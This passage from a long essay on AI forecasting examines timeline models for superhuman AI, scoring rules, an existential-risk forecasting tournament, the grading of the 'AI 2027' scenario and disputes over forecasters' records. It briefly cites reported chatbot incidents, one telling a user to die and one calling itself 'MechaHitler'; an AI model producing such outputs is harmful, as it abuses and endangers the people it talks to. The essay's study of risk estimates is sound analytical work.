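The choice of curve can matter more than any input. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were nearly indistinguishable, but by 2030 one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving a plausible reason to ignore certain data points. Depending on the curve, AI systems reach Jurkovic's threshold as early as mid-2026, as late as 2031, or never. titotal endorsed none of the six, and the forecasters said they liked this part of the critique. The data didn't determine which curve was right, so the forecasters' confidence in theirs had to rest on something else.

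Changes to the model's structure also moved the forecasters' own dates the most. The May 2025 revision, which followed suggestions from a reader called Peter Johnson, postponed the first method's median by 18 months, to February 2029. About 13 of those months came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement in software takes more research.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which still extends METR's trend but represents computing power, research staff and the automation of research separately. With Lifland's median inputs, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the first of the old methods did with median inputs and superexponential growth (January 2027). About two of those years come from a smaller boost to research before the superhuman coder exists.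 Slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing power that experiments need, and updated inputs each account for roughly one more. The AI Futures Project says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. In January 2026 it corrected an error in the comparison, which made the new model's date slightly later.

METR, which is outside the group, published another replacement in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its model has eight inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. The share of research tasks that AI systems can do, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software improve. People do the remaining tasks, which limit the speed of research, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. That makes it twice as productive at f = 50%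 and 100 times as productive at f = 99%. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

This date is close to the AI Futures Model's, but that is only slightly reassuring, because the two models predict different milestones and many of the simpler one's assumptions come from the other. Thomas Kwa built the simpler model in about 15 hours and calls his inputs educated guesses. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. One of titotal's six curves shows progress stalling, so a sceptic can accept every equation and still reject the date.

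Kwa also reports that changing one input to the AI Futures Model can move its forecast for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049, the most striking sensitivity in either model. The input sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the input's value.

### Comparing the model with other data

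A forecaster can check a model by running it backwards and comparing the results with what happened. When titotal did this with the part that represents help from AI systems, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that such help had sped up software progress by 3% to 30%. The model also gave a multiplier below 1 for some past years, which makes no sense if 1 stands for research without AI help.

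The cause was a bug in how the code filled in the values of Lifland's multiplier between its start at 1.1 and the 8.5 it reaches when the superhuman coder arrives. The code took the geometric mean of the two, so the multiplier halfway was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The bug greatly exaggerated the help from AI systems in the years before the superhuman coder. Fixing it moved the median about nine months later, and the forecasters admit that they would have found the bug if they had run the model backwards before publishing.

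With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matches past time horizons much better than before, and the exponential curve matches the earliest ones worse. The forecasters attribute the superexponential curve's match partly to luck. The match is also weak evidence because they had seen those data when they chose their inputs. They give little weight to systems older than GPT-3.5, which METR tested on a different kind of task, while titotal objects that leaving GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the graph makes the curve look better than it is.

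Data from after the forecast are a fairer test. By December 2025, the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's median inputs implied, and this alone accounts for 0.6 of the five years by which the new model postponed the date. The dated predictions in "AI 2027" provide another such test. But the most useful data may never be collected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, worried that METR would have largely given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because long tasks cost so much to build and to try out on people. Without those measurements, nobody could tell whether growth was still exponential or had become faster than exponential.

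### Looking for results that hardly depend on the inputs

If a large change in an important input barely changes the answer, the model's structure alone may be determining the answer. In the formula for the superexponential curve, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows, so the total time cannot exceed T/a. With T = 4.5 months and a = 10%, an infinite number of doublings takes 45 months. As titotal pointed out, the time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value and however demanding the definition of a superhuman coder.

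If the horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching Lifland's threshold would take about 36 more doublings. Those doublings would add more than 13 years on the exponential curve and eight months on the superexponential curve. A Reddit user ran the full simulation, which mixes the curves, from the same starting point. The most likely date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

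Switching an assumption off won't always reveal a problem like this. One blogger, suspicious of superexponential growth, set its probability to about zero in the code without noticing how strange the curve was (*The practical value of flawed models*).

The forecasters reply that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed alone. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI systems are, so a system with a much shorter horizon would also take much longer to double it. On their curve, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would have taken about 159 years. This is a good answer to the paradox, and it means that anyone testing the model should vary the starting horizon and the doubling time together. But it doesn't remove the 45-month limit. The choice of *T* and *a* largely determines the forecast, and there is hardly any evidence for the value of *a*.

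Their case for such growth is mainly theoretical. A system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over between tasks. titotal doubts this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

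The theoretical argument makes an eventual upward bend plausible, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or that the value of a is 10% rather than 2%. Lifland's own judgements of the difficulty of each doubling suggested that the curve is too steep at short horizons, but he has kept it, with a median of 8% for a, because he found no better curve that was as simple.

### What the two sides still dispute

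| titotal's criticism | The forecasters' answer |
|---|---|
| The help from AI systems has implausible values in the past | Accepted as a bug worth nine months |
| The published graph isn't from the model | Accepted, though they think it did little harm |
| The RE-Bench step serves no purpose | Mostly accepted, and the new model omits it |
| Shorter delays before release don't support the steep curve | Accepted, and they dropped the argument |
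| Superexponential growth got too much weight | Disputed, and they now think 45% was too low |
| The model has too many inputs for so few data | Disputed, because they would have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition |
| Forecasters shouldn't override a fitted curve by judgement | Disputed, because they may know that the trend is misleading |
| People shouldn't base life decisions on such a model | Disputed, because the alternative is intuition alone |

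The corrections that titotal and Johnson prompted, along with a few smaller ones the forecasters initiated, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%, which is still a serious possibility for anyone who accepts the rest of the model.

Both sides of the last dispute are partly right. As the forecasters say, someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about AI, and a rough model at least makes that assumption visible. But titotal is right that graphs and simulations can make guesses look like measurements. The forecasters have since added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

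### Allowing for a wrong model

An audit finds only some of the mistakes, so a person's overall belief has to allow for the rest. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give the general formula:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X is the event, such as a catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability that the argument gives, and P(X|not A) is the fallback estimate, the probability of the event if the argument is unsound. Suppose a model says 90%, its builder thinks it has a 70% chance of being sound, and her fallback estimate is 5%. Her overall estimate should be:

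0.90 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.645, or 64.5%

The fallback estimate is what she would believe if she learned that this argument had failed. It shouldn't be zero, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. She might start from a base rate, from other arguments for the same conclusion, or from the estimates of people who don't rely on this argument. If she used estimates that do rely on it, she would be counting the argument after assuming it is unsound.

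How much the fallback matters depends on the model's estimate. Two possible fallbacks are the median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, 0.12% and 20%. With the model that gives 90%, the overall estimate is 63% using the first fallback and 69% using the second. If a sceptic's model gives 0.1% and also has a 70% chance of being sound, the overall estimate is 0.11% using the first and 6.1% using the second. A very low estimate is therefore only as reliable as its fallback. Ord and his co-authors were concerned with this kind of case, such as reports that a particle collider has a minute chance of destroying the Earth.

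The 70% also needs a basis, and the obvious one is the record of similar models. Within eight months of publishing the "AI 2027" model, its builders had postponed its dates by years. According to the *Response*, correcting some key inputs in an older model by the researcher Tom Davidson moved its median for transformative AI earlier, from about 2040 to about 2030. The record also shows that the failures that make a model "unsound" vary widely in size. One bug shifted the dates by nine months, and a missing mechanism can shift them by far more. It helps to define A as the absence of any mistake that would change the answer substantially, and to say what counts as substantial.

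Lifland uses his judgement to make this kind of allowance. In April 2025, he set his overall median for the superhuman coder later than either method's because he expected unknown problems to slow things down, and he was later glad he had. With the new model, he moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and partly because developers may run short of training data. He also set his 90th percentile at 2085, later than the model's 2062.

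### When the premises are uncertain

Someone who multiplies premises may be unsure of each probability she enters. Suppose an argument has three independent premises, and for each one the right probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Premises at 0.9 | Number of combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
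| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean product is 12.5%, the same as if she had entered 0.5 for every premise. But half of the combinations give less than 1%, and the combination with the highest product accounts for nearly three quarters of the mean. Uncertain premises need distributions because a single figure of 12.5% doesn't show this spread.

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow applied this idea to AI in an essay called *"Dissolving" AI Risk*. He collected people's estimates for the steps of Carlsmith's argument, drew a value for each step at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. Most results were low and a minority were very high. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is small, and his best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from AI that escapes control was about 1.6%. That figure is the geometric mean of the odds, converted to a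 probability, which gives high values less weight than the ordinary mean does. In the example with three premises, this method gives 3.2%, while the ordinary mean gives 12.5%.

One objection is that Carlsmith's premises are correlated, since several depend on how hard alignment is. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. Drawing each premise independently ignores this correlation and produces too many cases that mix high and low probabilities, which have low products. If all three premises in the example were 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.1 in the other half, the mean product would be 36.5%, and half of the cases would have a product of 72.9%. The same objection applies to METR's simpler timeline model, which draws its basic inputs independently. Lifland and colleagues drew positively correlated gaps in their second method for this reason.

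The other objection is that decisions depend on the mean. At a mean risk of 12.5%, a precaution that costs 5% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking. Someone who used 3.2% instead would reject it and be worse off on average. Froolow's title echoes *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, in which Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord used distributions to show that we may well be alone in the galaxy even if the average number of civilisations is high. The distribution matters there because people want to know how likely it is that the number is zero. With AI, they want the probability of a single event, and uncertainty about that probability averages out.

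This second objection seems right, so Froolow's method is a poor reason to lower an estimate, but it is more useful for deciding what to investigate. In the example, learning that one premise has a probability of 0.1 would cut the mean from 12.5% to 2.5%, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking. Learning that the probability is 0.9 would raise the mean to 22.5%.

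## Scoring forecasts that have resolved

An audit can find mistakes in a model before anyone knows how events will turn out. Once some forecasts have resolved, the people who made them can be scored. Such scores exist for AI progress but not for AI catastrophes.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

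Brier score = (p − o)²

Under the Brier score, someone who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The original version also counts the probability of the event not happening, which doubles every score. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* uses that version to describe a large forecasting tournament. On that scale, a forecaster who is always 80% sure and right 80% of the time would score 0.32, about the middle of the field. One who is 93% sure and right 93% of the time would score about 0.13, close to the best superforecasters. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because they know more, so the score measures more than calibration.

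The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance scores −0.22 if it happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p. Her expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can change only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Her expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This score is highest when p equals q, the only point where its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero.

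Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and o, someone who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain. Even a rule with this property can fail in a contest where only the top scorer wins a prize, because reporting a more extreme probability than one believes may be the best way to finish first.

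The two rules differ most for extreme probabilities. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1 but a logarithmic score of minus infinity. If two people give 1% and 0.1% to an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores differ by 2.3. The logarithmic score is therefore better for rare disasters. It also fits Bayes' rule, since the difference between two people's logarithmic scores on a question is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their models.

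Comparing forecasters on rare events takes many questions under any scoring rule. If the true risk is 3%, and one forecaster says 3% while another says 0.38%, it takes about 80 independent questions of that kind to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first. Extinction by 2100 is a single question, so researchers have looked for evidence in forecasts of other things.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

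The estimates of 3% and 0.38% come from the largest such attempt, the tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. They discussed 59 questions, which the institute now counts as 172, apparently because many had several parts or dates. The organisers' invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, describes three time ranges: under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more.

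Participants first forecast alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members of the merged groups debated again and resubmitted their forecasts.

Nobody would be left to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the organisers instead rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants, accurate forecasts of smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, and accurate guesses of what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring.

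The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, a difference of a factor of eight in odds. The two groups agreed on questions with good past data, such as global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

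*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long-range risk. Karger and colleagues attribute this to people looking for confirming evidence more freely when results are unlikely to embarrass them.

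That explanation fits the data, but so does a more charitable one. A worried person who thinks the danger starts with AGI, and that AGI is decades away, would make moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The overestimate of other people's worry is harder to explain this way and looks more like a mistake.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the debate had been too superficial to change minds. He wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small fraction of the participants. The organisers had asked everyone to focus on at least 15 questions, and he would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. Many superforecasters he met suspected that recent AI progress was hype. So the tournament provides good evidence that ordinary debate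 across many topics doesn't close the gap, and much weaker evidence about what long, focused work between specialists could achieve.

### Who was more accurate by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

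Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

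However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

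On AI progress, both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters were more so. Three of the questions concerned scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Brier scores and ratios below follow from the institute's probabilities, treating each result as an event that happened:

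| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Brier score, experts | Brier score, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The benchmark results are surprising because the original tournament report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, found "little or no separation" between the groups on the same three benchmarks for 2030. Both findings can be true, because two groups can agree on the most likely score and still give very different probabilities to an unusually high one.

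The superforecasters were closer than the experts on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect optimism about technology in general.

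Another series of contests had a similar result for AI. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Results on MATH and similar tests fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Superforecasters from the company Hypermind missed by the widest margins. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still predicted too little progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus.

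Respondents to a survey called AI 2025 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would be 88% by the end of 2025, and it was 81%. They overestimated that score, but they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of the overshoot. Still, it shows that benchmark forecasts aren't always too low, as they were in the earlier contests.

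### Why 65 to 1 is far too high

The product of the four ratios in the table is about 65. If the ratios could be treated as independent evidence, then by Bayes' rule someone who began with no preference between the two groups' models of AI progress would end up favouring the experts' model by about 65 to 1.

Multiplying is correct only if the four results are independent under each model, and they clearly weren't. Large language models improved quickly, which raised scores on all the tests at once. A forecaster who had known the MATH result in advance would have given much higher probabilities to the other three.

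In the extreme case, each group believed that any world with an olympiad gold by July 2025 would also have the three benchmark results. The probability of all four would then equal the probability of the gold medal, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, and the ratio would fall from 65 to 3.7.

A less extreme case gives nearly the same answer. Suppose both groups agreed that each result had an 80% chance if AI progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow, and that the results were otherwise independent. The experts must then have put the chance of fast progress at about 27% to give each result 25%, and the superforecasters must have put it at about 7% to give each result 10%. The probability of all four results is 10.9% for the experts and 2.7% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the separate ratios would give 2.5⁴, or 39.

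The four successes in this example are mostly evidence that progress was fast, and a fifth would add little. The forecasters weren't independent either, since they had debated in groups before submitting their final answers. The benchmark results are scores on a scale, so the likelihood ratio also depends on whether "result" means the exact score or any score at least that high. A ratio of perhaps 3 to 10 in favour of the experts' view of progress seems defensible, which is some evidence for that view but much weaker than a ratio of 65.

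### What accuracy on AI progress says about danger

The tournament's organisers hoped that people with good short-range records would agree about the long-range risks. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

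Short-range skill may be irrelevant to forecasting extinction, or luck may have hidden a real correlation. With so few resolved questions, a participant's score is partly luck. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as only 0.15. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The finding rules out a strong relationship between overall accuracy and views on risk, but it can't rule out a modest one between accuracy about AI and views on AI risk.

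There is a decent argument for such a relationship. Low risk estimates often depend on slow progress, and the superforecasters who gave the olympiad result a 2.3% chance also gave transformative AI by 2070 only 3.75%. Anyone repeatedly surprised by how fast AI advances should expect transformative AI sooner than they did, which in an argument like Carlsmith's raises the final risk estimate in proportion. People who saw the progress coming may also understand the technology better, in which case their views on how it could fail deserve some extra weight.

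But timelines account for only part of the gap. When a follow-up survey asked the superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median for AI-caused extinction was 1%, still a third of the experts' 3%. The gap would be larger if the experts also raised their estimate under that assumption. According to Astral Codex Ten, most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would cause a catastrophe. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century.

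A person can also forecast benchmarks well and doubt that they mean much. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than others did. But it notes that someone may expect rapid gains on tests and still think general intelligence is far away, and it cites this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

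For most premises about AI risk, the case against relying on a person's forecasting record seems stronger than the case for it. A good record on benchmarks supports a person's view of how fast AI will improve. But it provides very little evidence about whether capable systems will seek power or whether people could stop them, because a forecast of a mathematics score doesn't depend on either.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, it is 0.91 / 0.99, or about 0.92, which gives hardly anyone a reason to change their mind.

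### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is harder to score than a tournament because it is a story and doesn't attach a probability to each event. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that more detail makes a story less likely to be true. He also said that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A Brier score needs a probability, so they measured pace instead, where 1 means that an indicator is moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

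*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, scores the first year of the AI 2027 scenario. Progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Indicator | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from a start of 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
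| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors averaged within categories first so that these seven wouldn't dominate. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice is sensible, since most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power achieves. But they graded their own work and chose among methods that gave different answers.

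The choice changes the end of the forecast period by nearly a year. In the scenario, AI systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 32 months after publication in April 2025. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which are the dates the authors give. Dividing by 0.84 would end the period in mid-2028. The authors also expect slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

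Two other grades depend on the baseline. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the project had published by mistake. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a reply from the scenario's side said this was mostly because the project had revised its estimate of the speed-up. The scenario was written before METR published a trial in which developers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project commented that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year. A forecaster who is wrong about the starting point can get a poor grade for growth even if growth is on schedule.

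The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but this is weaker evidence. They admit that one passage, on how companies train AI systems to follow a written set of rules, was already true when they published it. Other predictions are open to interpretation. The scenario expected no more incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. The authors mention a potential counterexample, in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", but they can't say how much it should count because users partly prompted it.

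A reader who commented on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out a larger limitation, which is that benchmarks and revenue can be graded rigorously, but nobody can grade the claim that a system is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The scenario's warning depends heavily on that claim. A pace of 65% is therefore evidence about when dangerous systems might exist, but very little evidence about whether they would kill anyone.

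### Disputes over individual records

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post he wrote in 2021. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't come.

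A forecaster's record can look impressive because readers hear about it only after the forecasts come true. If 1,000 people each guess the answers to ten even-odds questions, at least one of them will probably get all ten right by luck. Kokotajlo's post was far more detailed than a set of ten such guesses, so luck is a poor explanation for its accuracy. Still, judging how much credit he deserves would require looking at everyone who published a similar forecast in 2021.

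The dispute over Yudkowsky's record was about selected failures. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. This is the same Ben Garfinkel who reviewed Carlsmith's argument. His examples include these:

- In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
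- In 2001, he apparently expected his small team to build an AI system beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement producing an AI system that rewrites itself and soon transforms the world. Hanson thought data and computing power mattered more, and recent progress has needed huge amounts of both.
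- By the early 2010s, he put the chance of doom at around 50%, although, in Garfinkel's view, his arguments still had important gaps.

Only the first two are clearly failed forecasts. The judgement on the others depends partly on whether one accepts Garfinkel's criticisms. Yudkowsky has also disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replies that the nanotechnology forecast is still informative because, like Yudkowsky's present view, it was a very confident and unusual prediction of doom from a new technology.

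Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. In a later comment he added that new members of the community tended not to know about the failures.

The researcher Richard Ngo wrote the first long reply, in which he called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false" on any reasonable interpretation. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he argued that most other people have no comparable failures only because they never made big claims, and that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. He thought the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over the preceding decade was much stronger evidence. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker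 is different from giving good probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave an example of why it matters. He took Yudkowsky's probability of doom from AI to be about 99.99%. On that view, work to prevent extinction from engineered diseases makes a difference in only one world in 10,000, compared with more than half of worlds for someone who puts the risk from AI below 50%. Ngo thought one should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then take the rest of his outlook seriously, instead of adopting his numbers one by one.

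Garfinkel's list can't show how overconfident Yudkowsky is. Someone who makes 200 predictions at 90% confidence and is perfectly calibrated will get about 20 of them wrong, and a critic can pick the worst six. Measuring overconfidence would require all 200. Ngo's argument has a similar weakness, since a community that Yudkowsky helped to found could have moved towards his views because he was right or because he was influential. The examples do establish that a person can be confident, well informed and badly wrong about when a technology will arrive, which is enough to answer anyone who treats Yudkowsky's confidence alone as evidence of doom.

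Vague wording makes a forecast hard to score even when the result is clear. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades claims by many named people, rates this statement as mostly false. His Brier score would be 0.26 if "probably" meant 51% and 0.98 if it meant 99%. Aidan McLau gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.36, a modest penalty because he gave only 60%.

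### Rules for a fair track record

- Include every forecast the person made in a chosen period or publication, and choose it before looking at the results. If the examples were picked by hand, say who picked them and why.
- Score only claims with a probability, a deadline and a clear test. List vague claims separately, even when they look like obvious hits or misses.
- Compare people on the same questions, since an average score says little when one person answered easy questions and another hard ones. Include the no-change rule and a simple trend in the comparison.
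- Treat questions with a common cause as closer to one question than to several. Four surprises about language models may be worth little more than one.
- Let someone other than the forecaster decide the unclear cases, and fix the method of averaging before the results are in.
- Don't count silence as accuracy. Someone who made no forecasts has no record, good or bad.
- Say which premise the record concerns. Good forecasts of test scores are a reason to trust someone's timelines, while trust in their views on alignment needs forecasts of how AI systems behave.

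## Weighing evidence from AI systems

Forecasts of test scores are mostly evidence about how fast AI improves. To judge whether AI systems will seek power, and whether people could stop them, researchers need to observe how the systems behave. They now have evidence from tests of dangerous abilities, from experiments and from at least one large security breach, and worried researchers and sceptics often cite the same findings. An observation favours one model of AI risk over another only if it was more probable under one than under the other. The best proof of that difference is a record of both probabilities from before anyone knew the result.

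### When both sides update correctly

Take again the sceptic at 0.12% and the worried researcher at 20%. Suppose they agree that a certain finding has a 50% chance of turning up if the catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and if the finding turns up, both multiply their odds by 5:

| | Sceptic | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before | 0.12% | 20% |
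| Odds before | 0.0012 | 0.25 |
| Odds after | 0.0060 | 1.25 |
| Estimate after | 0.6% | 56% |

As with the ratio of 2 in the first section, the gap grows, here from 20 to 55 percentage points, while the worried researcher's odds stay about 208 times the sceptic's.

The sceptic would need much stronger evidence to reach even 10%:

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.0012 / 0.9988) ≈ 92

Evidence that strong would take the worried researcher to 96%. Three findings with a ratio of 5 each would also be enough, since the ratios multiply to 125, but only if the findings were independent. Findings about AI systems often share a cause, as the benchmark results in the 2022 tournament did.

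The same finding is much weaker evidence about whose model is better. Before seeing it, the worried researcher should have given it a probability of 18% (0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 10%), and the sceptic about 10%. These probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.8, so a bystander who considered the two models equally credible should raise the probability of the worried researcher's model from 50% to 64%.

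In real disputes, people seldom agree on the two probabilities in the ratio, and they usually estimate them after they know the result, when hindsight can distort them. Writing the probabilities down beforehand prevents that distortion. It also commits both people to how they will update if the finding doesn't turn up. In the example, the probability of not seeing the finding is 50% if the catastrophe is coming and 90% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.56. The worried researcher would then have to lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 12%.

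### Tests of dangerous abilities

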